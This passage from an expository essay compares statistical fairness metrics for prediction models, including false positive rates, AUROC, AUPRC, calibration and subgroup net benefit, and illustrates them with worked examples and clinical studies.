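Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. Long argues that he can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in section 1. A higher FPR gives nobody a complaint of unfair treatment if it gives nobody a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Suppose the teacher then grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, three of them wrong. Section 1's FPR is still only 15%, but Filbert now has a reason to prefer his own section,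 even though its FPR is higher.

The argument depends on what causes the gap. Long describes Filbert's risk of error as 20%, but 20% is the chance that a B is wrong once the teacher has given it. Before grading, a typical A paper has a 10% chance of a wrong B in section 1 and a 40% chance in section 2. If the teacher ignores the section, the rates can differ this much only by chance or because the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. That resemblance may be nobody's fault, or the grading rubric may suit one section's way of writing better than the other's.

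Face recognition is an example of the second possibility. The laboratory measured FPRs only on people who were not in the database, and the gaps arose because the algorithms were worse at telling some groups' faces apart. NIST names under-representation in the training images as a possible cause. Differences in base rates do not explain these gaps, so the usual defense of unequal FPRs does not apply. The gaps could also be unfair by Long's own standard, since the same similarity score would probably be weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white man.

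Long also considers a program that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest, so a false positive benefits the person flagged. If Black defendants have the higher base rate, equalizing FPRs would mean raising the threshold for them, and some would lose a payment that white defendants at the same risk would receive.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman defends comparing errors across groups. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may reveal how a decision-maker weighs the two errors. In the COMPAS data, this ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and about 0.8 for white defendants. Hellman says such a gap is a reason to suspect unfairness, not that it is unfair in itself. She also argues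 that US law allows more use of race to improve an algorithm's accuracy than many people assume.

That evidence is weaker when the groups have different risk distributions. Groups G and H, introduced earlier, had the same threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine false alarms to find one more case. G had 800 false alarms and 90 missed cases, a ratio of 8.9, while H had 160 and 98, a ratio of 1.6. The ratios differ even though the model's owner weighed the errors identically in both groups. Hellman's suspicion would be a reasonable ground for investigating here, but investigators should find no unfairness in the threshold.

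*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) takes the case against error rates further. Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it uses all the relevant information and ignores which room a person is in, yet its error rates can still differ between the rooms.

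For example, suppose each room holds 100 people. In one room, half the coins have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance. In the other, the chances are 60% and 40%. About 50 coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal, but the expected FPR is 20% in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal FPRs, or any of the other common criteria except possibly calibration within groups. Calibration is not sufficient for fairness, however, because a calibrated model can still use poor data about one group.

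Long argues that when groups have different base rates, a calibrated predictor with one threshold will have a higher FPR in the group with the higher base rate. This claim is not fully general, since Camp's theorem needs a further condition on the score distributions. Hedden's argument requires only that the groups have different distributions of risk, even if their base rates are equal.

*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that Hedden's case is unlike most real predictions because the algorithm uses each coin's own chance, whereas most models predict a person's outcome from data about other people who seem similar. The choice of who counts as similar can work better for one group than for another, so group metrics may still matter. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) goes further and argues that worse predictions for a systematically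 disadvantaged group can be objectionable even apart from the decisions that follow.

Benjamin Eva (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking*, proposes another criterion for risk scores: the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. If 2% of one group and 1% of another have the outcome, the average scores should differ by one percentage point. Scores that average 4% and 1% would exaggerate the difference. Strongly calibrated scores always meet this criterion, because their averages equal the base rates.

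Eva's criterion depends on base rates, so errors in the base rates affect it too. If police record a larger share of one group's offenses, a model can match the recorded difference exactly and still overstate the real one. The criterion is also easy to meet when outcomes are rare. Average scores of 6% and 5% would pass in the example above, although they overestimate both risks and make one group's risk look 1.2 times the other's when it is actually twice as high.

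Even Long accepts that FPRs can matter indirectly. If many innocent people in one community face detention, each additional detention may do more damage there, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community. Unequal FPRs can also be a sign of miscalibration or underlying inequality. Employers or neighbors might also draw harmful conclusions from a community's high FPR.

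### The Aequitas fairness tree

*Aequitas*, an auditing toolkit that Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues released in 2018, turns some of these considerations into a decision tree. Users first choose whether they care about who is selected or about errors. Those who choose errors then specify whether the intervention punishes or helps people, and whether it reaches only a very small share of the population.

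| | Reaches very few people | Reaches more people |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes | False discovery rate | False positive rate |
| Helps | False omission rate | False negative rate |

For rare punitive flags, the tree therefore recommends the false discovery rate instead of the FPR. This avoids comparing FPRs that are all close to zero. But the false discovery rate can differ greatly between groups simply because the outcome is less common in one of them, as with groups J and K. The FPR ratio and the number of false alarms would better measure the burden on innocent people.

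For rare helpful flags, the tree recommends comparing false omission rates (the share of unflagged people with the outcome), which has a similar problem. When the model found 40% of the cases in both C and D, the rates were 1.2% and 0.6%, because the outcome was twice as common in C. By this metric, the model appears to serve C worse, although it misses the same share of cases in each group. In a later version of the tree, the team recommends comparing TPRs when help can reach only a small fraction of the people who need it.

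It can also be hard to say whether an intervention punishes or helps. Amsterdam presented Smart Check partly as a way to keep residents from falling into debt by receiving benefits they were not entitled to. An early check might have prevented a large repayment for an applicant who had made an honest mistake, but it meant only an unnecessary investigation for someone who had done nothing wrong. The tree's punitive branch therefore fits the false positives better than it fits the program as a whole.

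## Metrics that use risk scores or the value of decisions

The TPR, the FPR and the selection rate describe a model at one threshold. They treat a patient just below the threshold the same as a patient with almost no risk, so they use little of the information in the scores when the threshold is strict. Other metrics compare how well the scores rank people, how closely the scores match people's real risks, or how much good the resulting decisions do.

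### Ranking within a group

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections) measures how well risk scores rank cases above non-cases. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To compare groups, auditors usually calculate the AUROC separately for each group, comparing cases only with non-cases from the same group.

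Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, used answers to a depression questionnaire to predict suicide attempts among 130,028 patients aged 12 to 17 at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. In the year after their last screening, 549 of them (0.42%) had a recorded attempt. These are the results for the best model:

| | Patients | Attempts | Base rate | AUROC (95% interval) |
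|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 36,603 | 200 | 0.55% | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.83) |
| White | 70,776 | 261 | 0.37% | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) |
| Girls | 64,498 | 433 | 0.67% | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.81) |
| Boys | 65,520 | 116 | 0.18% | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) |

Neither the racial difference nor the sex difference was statistically significant, and Tsui and colleagues conclude that the model showed "good fairness". The interval for the racial difference runs from −0.06 to 0.02, which rules out a large gap in ranking. The interval does not show whose attempts a clinic would catch, because that depends on the threshold.

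The AUROC is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. A program that can follow up only 1% of patients will never have an FPR much above 1%, so almost all of that average comes from thresholds it could not use. Two groups can therefore have the same AUROC but very different TPRs at the thresholds the program could use.

Equal treatment also does not guarantee equal AUROCs. The model scored everyone's risk correctly in groups G and H, but the AUROC is 0.80 in G and 0.64 in H because most of H's cases occur among its many low-risk members. An AUROC gap, like a TPR gap, can therefore reflect different risk distributions.

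### Ranking between groups

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, a group's AUROC stays the same if the model underestimates the risk of everyone in that group by the same factor.

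Suppose groups L and M have 10,000 people each, 500 with a 20% risk and 9,500 with a 1% risk. That gives 195 cases per group. The model scores L correctly but gives everyone in M half their real risk, so M's scores are 10% and 0.5%. The AUROC is 0.74 in both groups, but at a threshold of 15% the model flags 100 of the 195 cases in L and none in M.

The cross-group AUC (xAUC) can detect this problem because it pairs cases from one group with non-cases from another. A case from L outranks a non-case from M 98% of the time, but a case from M outranks a non-case from L only 49% of the time. Unequal xAUCs don't prove bias, though. The scores for G and H are correct, but their xAUCs are 0.84 and 0.60 because cases in G more often come from high-risk people.

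The xAUC has a value for every combination of groups, so ten groups produce a table of 100 values. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one number per group instead. The group-level AUC (gAUC) uses every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one person belongs to the group. A second version, the group-level concordance index (gCI), measures how often the person whose event came first had the higher score.

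They tested both on PREVENT, an equation that predicts heart attacks and strokes caused by narrowed arteries. Their test data covered 166,088 US patients, 1.8% of whom had such an event.

| | AUC within group | gAUC | Concordance within group | gCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
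| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |

Only the group-level values differ noticeably between groups, and the two group-level metrics contradict each other. Asian patients have the lowest gAUC of the three racial groups but the highest gCI, and the same reversal occurs for Hispanic patients. The two metrics should mostly agree, because with events this rare, nearly every comparison in either one pairs a person who had an event with one who did not. Wang and colleagues call the patterns "related but not identical" and report no confidence intervals for these values. Without an explanation for the reversal, it is unclear which groups' members PREVENT ranks poorly.

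The gAUC also discards the information that makes the xAUC useful. With only two groups, every cross-group pair counts toward both groups' results. In the example above, the gAUC is 0.74 for both L and M, even though the model halves the predicted risk of everyone in M. Wang and colleagues treat this symmetry as a simplification that makes the metric easier to interpret. They also warn that the gAUC does not measure calibration and should not be used alone.

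### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots the PPV (precision) against the TPR (recall) at every threshold. Many researchers prefer the area under this curve, the AUPRC, when outcomes are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, gives the usual reason: the abundant negatives can dominate the AUROC, so even a large improvement in finding rare cases may barely change it.

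The AUPRC depends heavily on the base rate. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, but its AUPRC is roughly the base rate itself. The best model of Tsui and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.80 and an AUPRC of only 0.03, but that AUPRC is about seven times that of a random ranking. Differences in base rate also distort comparisons of AUPRC between groups. The test had the same TPR and FPR in groups J and K, but its PPV was 62% in J and 14% in K, where the outcome was rarer. If the TPRs and FPRs matched at every other threshold too, the AUROCs would be equal but J would have a much higher AUPRC.

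McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the AUPRC does not deserve its reputation. They begin by writing both areas in the same form. Take each case in turn, set the threshold t at that person's score, and average over all cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − average of [(1 − p) × FPR(t) / s(t)]

Here p is the base rate and s(t) is the selection rate at threshold t. Dividing by the selection rate gives false positives near the top of the ranking much more weight, because few people score that high.

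When a better model swaps a case with the non-case ranked just above it, the AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap occurs. The rise in the AUPRC depends on how much the swap raises the PPV at the case's position. Moving the first case from second place to first raises this PPV from 50% to 100%, while moving the tenth case from 101st place to 100th raises it only from 9.9% to 10%. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that a swap higher in the ranking always improves the AUPRC more than one lower down. This is slightly too strong, because a long run of cases between two mistakes can make the lower swap improve it more, but it is a good guide when cases are sparse.

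The fairness problem comes from where each group's members appear in the ranking. If a model is calibrated for a group with a very low base rate, few people in that group can have high scores. The mistakes near the top of the ranking then mostly involve the other group, and a team that chooses models by overall AUPRC gains most by fixing those. The paper's main fairness theorem shows that as one group's base rate approaches zero, the probability that the highest-ranked mistake lies entirely within the other group approaches one. The theorem does not show how strong the effect is at base rates such as 2% and 1%.

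McDermott and colleagues therefore ran simulations with two groups, which had base rates of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85 each. In one, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the overall AUPRC or AUROC. In another, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best of 15 results by either metric. Choosing by AUPRC favored the 5% group in both simulations, and in the second it lowered the 1% group's AUROC. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups. The simulations were small, with 200 people per group in the first and 100 in the second, so the 1% group had only one or two cases.

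The evidence from real data is weaker. Across four data sets, each divided by sex and by race, selection by AUPRC favored the group with the higher base rate more clearly where the groups' base rates differed more. Results were mixed where base rates were similar, and the trend is barely significant across the eight comparisons (p = 0.047).

Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 128 that claimed the AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 31 cited no source, and another 39 cited only sources that did not make the claim. Van Calster and colleagues likewise see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" for rare outcomes. They argue that the AUPRC is usually lower than the AUROC because it measures something different, and that it is unsuitable for most medical decisions because it ignores true negatives. *VAE-Inf* repeats the older view, citing a 2015 paper.

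The AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking is sometimes appropriate. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUPRC for choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives are costly and no groups need equal treatment. The top of the ranking also matters most for a program with a strict threshold, but the program can compare TPRs and PPVs directly at that threshold, without averaging over the rest of the curve.

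### Calibration at the threshold

Neither area shows whether a score of 20% means a 20% risk. An auditor can check this with a calibration plot for each group, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred. The region around the threshold matters most, because errors there change who gets flagged. In group M, scores were half the real risks, so a threshold of 15% corresponded to a real risk of 30%.

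Such errors occur in practice. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites a diabetes score, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, that systematically overestimated risk for non-Hispanic white people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people. If a clinic had used one threshold for everyone, white patients would have qualified for preventive care at a lower actual risk of diabetes than Black patients.

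Calibration matters most when a guideline fixes the threshold. US guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment above 20%. These thresholds are based on the balance between the benefits of treatment and its side effects. If that balance is the same in every group, fair treatment means applying the same threshold of actual risk to everyone, and error rates will differ between groups whose risk distributions differ.

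Using data on 25,619 people from six US cohort studies, researchers trained a model to equalize FPRs and false negative rates across Black women, white women, Black men and white men. This brought the groups' FPRs closer together at the 7.5% threshold but distorted the scores. People with a real risk of about 4% scored 7.5%, while a score of 20% corresponded to a real risk of about 44%. Recalibrating the original model separately for each group made its scores more accurate at 7.5% but widened the differences in false negative rates. An auditor who compared only error rates would have preferred the equalized model, even though its advice departed further from the guidelines.

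Recalibration worked less well at 20%. For Black men, it turned an overestimate of about 3 percentage points into an underestimate of about 7, with an interval from 20 points too low to 1 point too high. The researchers suspect this happened because too few people had high predicted risks.

When an outcome is rare, often too few people score near the decision threshold to estimate their risk precisely. Suppose 25 people in a group score close to a 20% threshold and five of them have the outcome. The observed risk is 20%, plus or minus about 16 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 250 people with similar scores. If one person in 400 scores in that range, the group would need about 100,000 members.

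Summary statistics can hide errors in the upper range of scores, because most people, and often most cases, have lower scores. Suppose the model gives a score of 10% to the 200 people in H whose risk is 20%, and a score of 1.2% to the 9,800 whose risk is 1%. It then predicts 137.6 cases, and 138 occur. The expected calibration error, a common summary that averages the size of the errors over everyone, is only 0.4 percentage points. Yet with a threshold of 15%, the model would miss all 200 high-risk people.

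### Net benefit

Net benefit combines true and false positives according to how much each matters. For a group of n people and a threshold t:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

The weight comes from treating the threshold t as the risk at which flagging someone does as much good as harm on average. At that risk, t times the benefit of a true positive equals (1 − t) times the harm of a false positive, so the harm is t / (1 − t) of the benefit. At a threshold of 20%, this is 0.25, so the harm of four false positives equals the benefit of one true positive.

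The table applies this weight to the strict threshold in the worked example. It also includes the lenient threshold, assuming that its users would accept 49 false alarms to find one more case (t = 2%).

| Per 10,000 people | A, strict (t = 20%) | B, strict (t = 20%) | A, lenient (t = 2%) | B, lenient (t = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| False positives | 30 | 20 | 990 | 1,485 |
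| False positives × weight | 7.5 | 5 | 20.2 | 30.3 |
| Net benefit | 32.5 | 15 | 59.8 | 49.7 |

At the strict threshold, the model yields 32.5 net true positives per 10,000 people in A and 15 in B. A's ten extra false alarms reduce its advantage by only 2.5, so the gap comes mostly from cases missed in B. At the lenient threshold, the TPRs are equal and the whole gap comes from B's additional false alarms. With only 100 cases in each group, the 17.5 gap at the strict threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 30.

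Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the model is useful in both groups. Flagging everyone at t = 20% would give a net benefit of −2,375 per 10,000. Van Calster and colleagues recommend always comparing a model with both alternatives, and plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds when people disagree about the right threshold. For a model that helps surgeons decide how to operate on ovarian tumors, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

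A rule that flags a fixed share of people, such as REACH VET's, does not show this balance, so t has to come from a separate judgment about benefit and harm. If it were acceptable to contact 49 veterans unnecessarily to reach one who would otherwise attempt or die by suicide, the program's net benefit in the 2018 data would be about 7 per 10,000 for legal-involved veterans and 0.3 per 10,000 for other patients. By this measure, legal-involved veterans gained far more, even though their FPR was much higher.

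### Comparing net benefit when base rates differ

Much of that contrast comes from the base rates. A model that found every case with no false alarms would have a net benefit equal to the base rate, which was 36 per 10,000 for legal-involved veterans and 3.3 for others. The same problem arises when comparing groups C and D. The model has the same TPR (40%) and PPV (50%) in both, but its net benefit at t = 20% is 60 per 10,000 in C and 30 in D because the outcome is twice as common in C.

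One solution is to divide net benefit by the base rate. This gives 30% for both C and D, and about 20% and 8% for the two groups of veterans. Van Calster and colleagues note that some decision scientists object to this standardization because the number of people who can benefit is an important part of a model's value.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, which the journal *Epidemiology* published in December 2025, take a different approach. They point out that a policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm where the disease is more common. Their subgroup net benefit therefore starts from each group's health before anyone uses the model:

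subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

The term 1 − p is the share of the group without the outcome, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in a true positive. If treatment prevents half the harm, the model raises group C from 9,800 to 9,830 per 10,000 and group D from 9,900 to 9,915. The health gap between them narrows from 100 to 85 because group C, which has more disease, gains more.

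Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this to 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large research database. Their model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that people with a risk of at least 15% could join a diet and exercise program. They assumed the program prevents 58% of cases.

| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 | Nobody treated | With the model | Gain |
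|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The gap between white and Asian people shrank by 48 per 10,000, with an interval from 32 to 66. A version of the model that did not use ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian people. Their subgroup net benefit was 32 lower, so leaving out ethnicity removed more than half of their gain.

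A smaller gap was not always an improvement. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups, by 25 per 10,000, but it did so by burdening both groups with false positives. Reports therefore need to give the change in each group as well as the gap.

The team's second example was lung cancer screening with limited capacity. When the program could scan only 3% of people, it had to choose between the largest total benefit and more benefit for the most deprived fifth of the population. Among the thresholds with the best available trade-offs, total net benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while net benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A lower threshold for deprived areas would therefore have reduced total net benefit only slightly.

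These results depend on assumed values for the threshold and the effect of treatment. The method also uses recorded outcomes, so a group whose cases doctors often miss would look healthier than it is. When the outcome is rare, every group's total is close to 10,000 regardless of the model's predictions, so the gains are more informative than the totals.

### What researchers propose and report

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) looked for fairness metrics relevant to models that predict patients' health. Their review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*), screened 820 records, included 42 publications and found 63 metrics. Only 19 had been proposed specifically for health care. Of the 63 metrics, 33 required a threshold, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured the clinical value of decisions.

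The team also judged which metrics are suitable for clinical models:

| Metric compared between groups | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended if paired with a calibration metric |
| AUPRC | Inadvisable |
| Calibration summaries | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group and a ranking metric |
| TPR and FPR | Use with caution and report both |
| Equalized odds | Inadvisable, because it merges two error rates into one figure |
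| Selection rate | Use with caution, and only if the groups' risks do not differ |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

Matos and colleagues are wary of TPRs and FPRs partly because researchers often choose thresholds arbitrarily. That objection is much weaker for a program such as REACH VET, whose threshold determines which patients get a call. Matos and colleagues judge the metrics qualitatively and say that subgroup net benefit still needs more testing. Van Calster and Collins helped write both this review and the 2024 guidance, so the agreement between the two documents on AUROC and AUPRC is not independent confirmation.

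They also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, but they did not extensively assess how people use the metrics in practice. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* gives some indication of that use. None of the 45 high-impact articles it covers, on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, evaluated a fairness metric.
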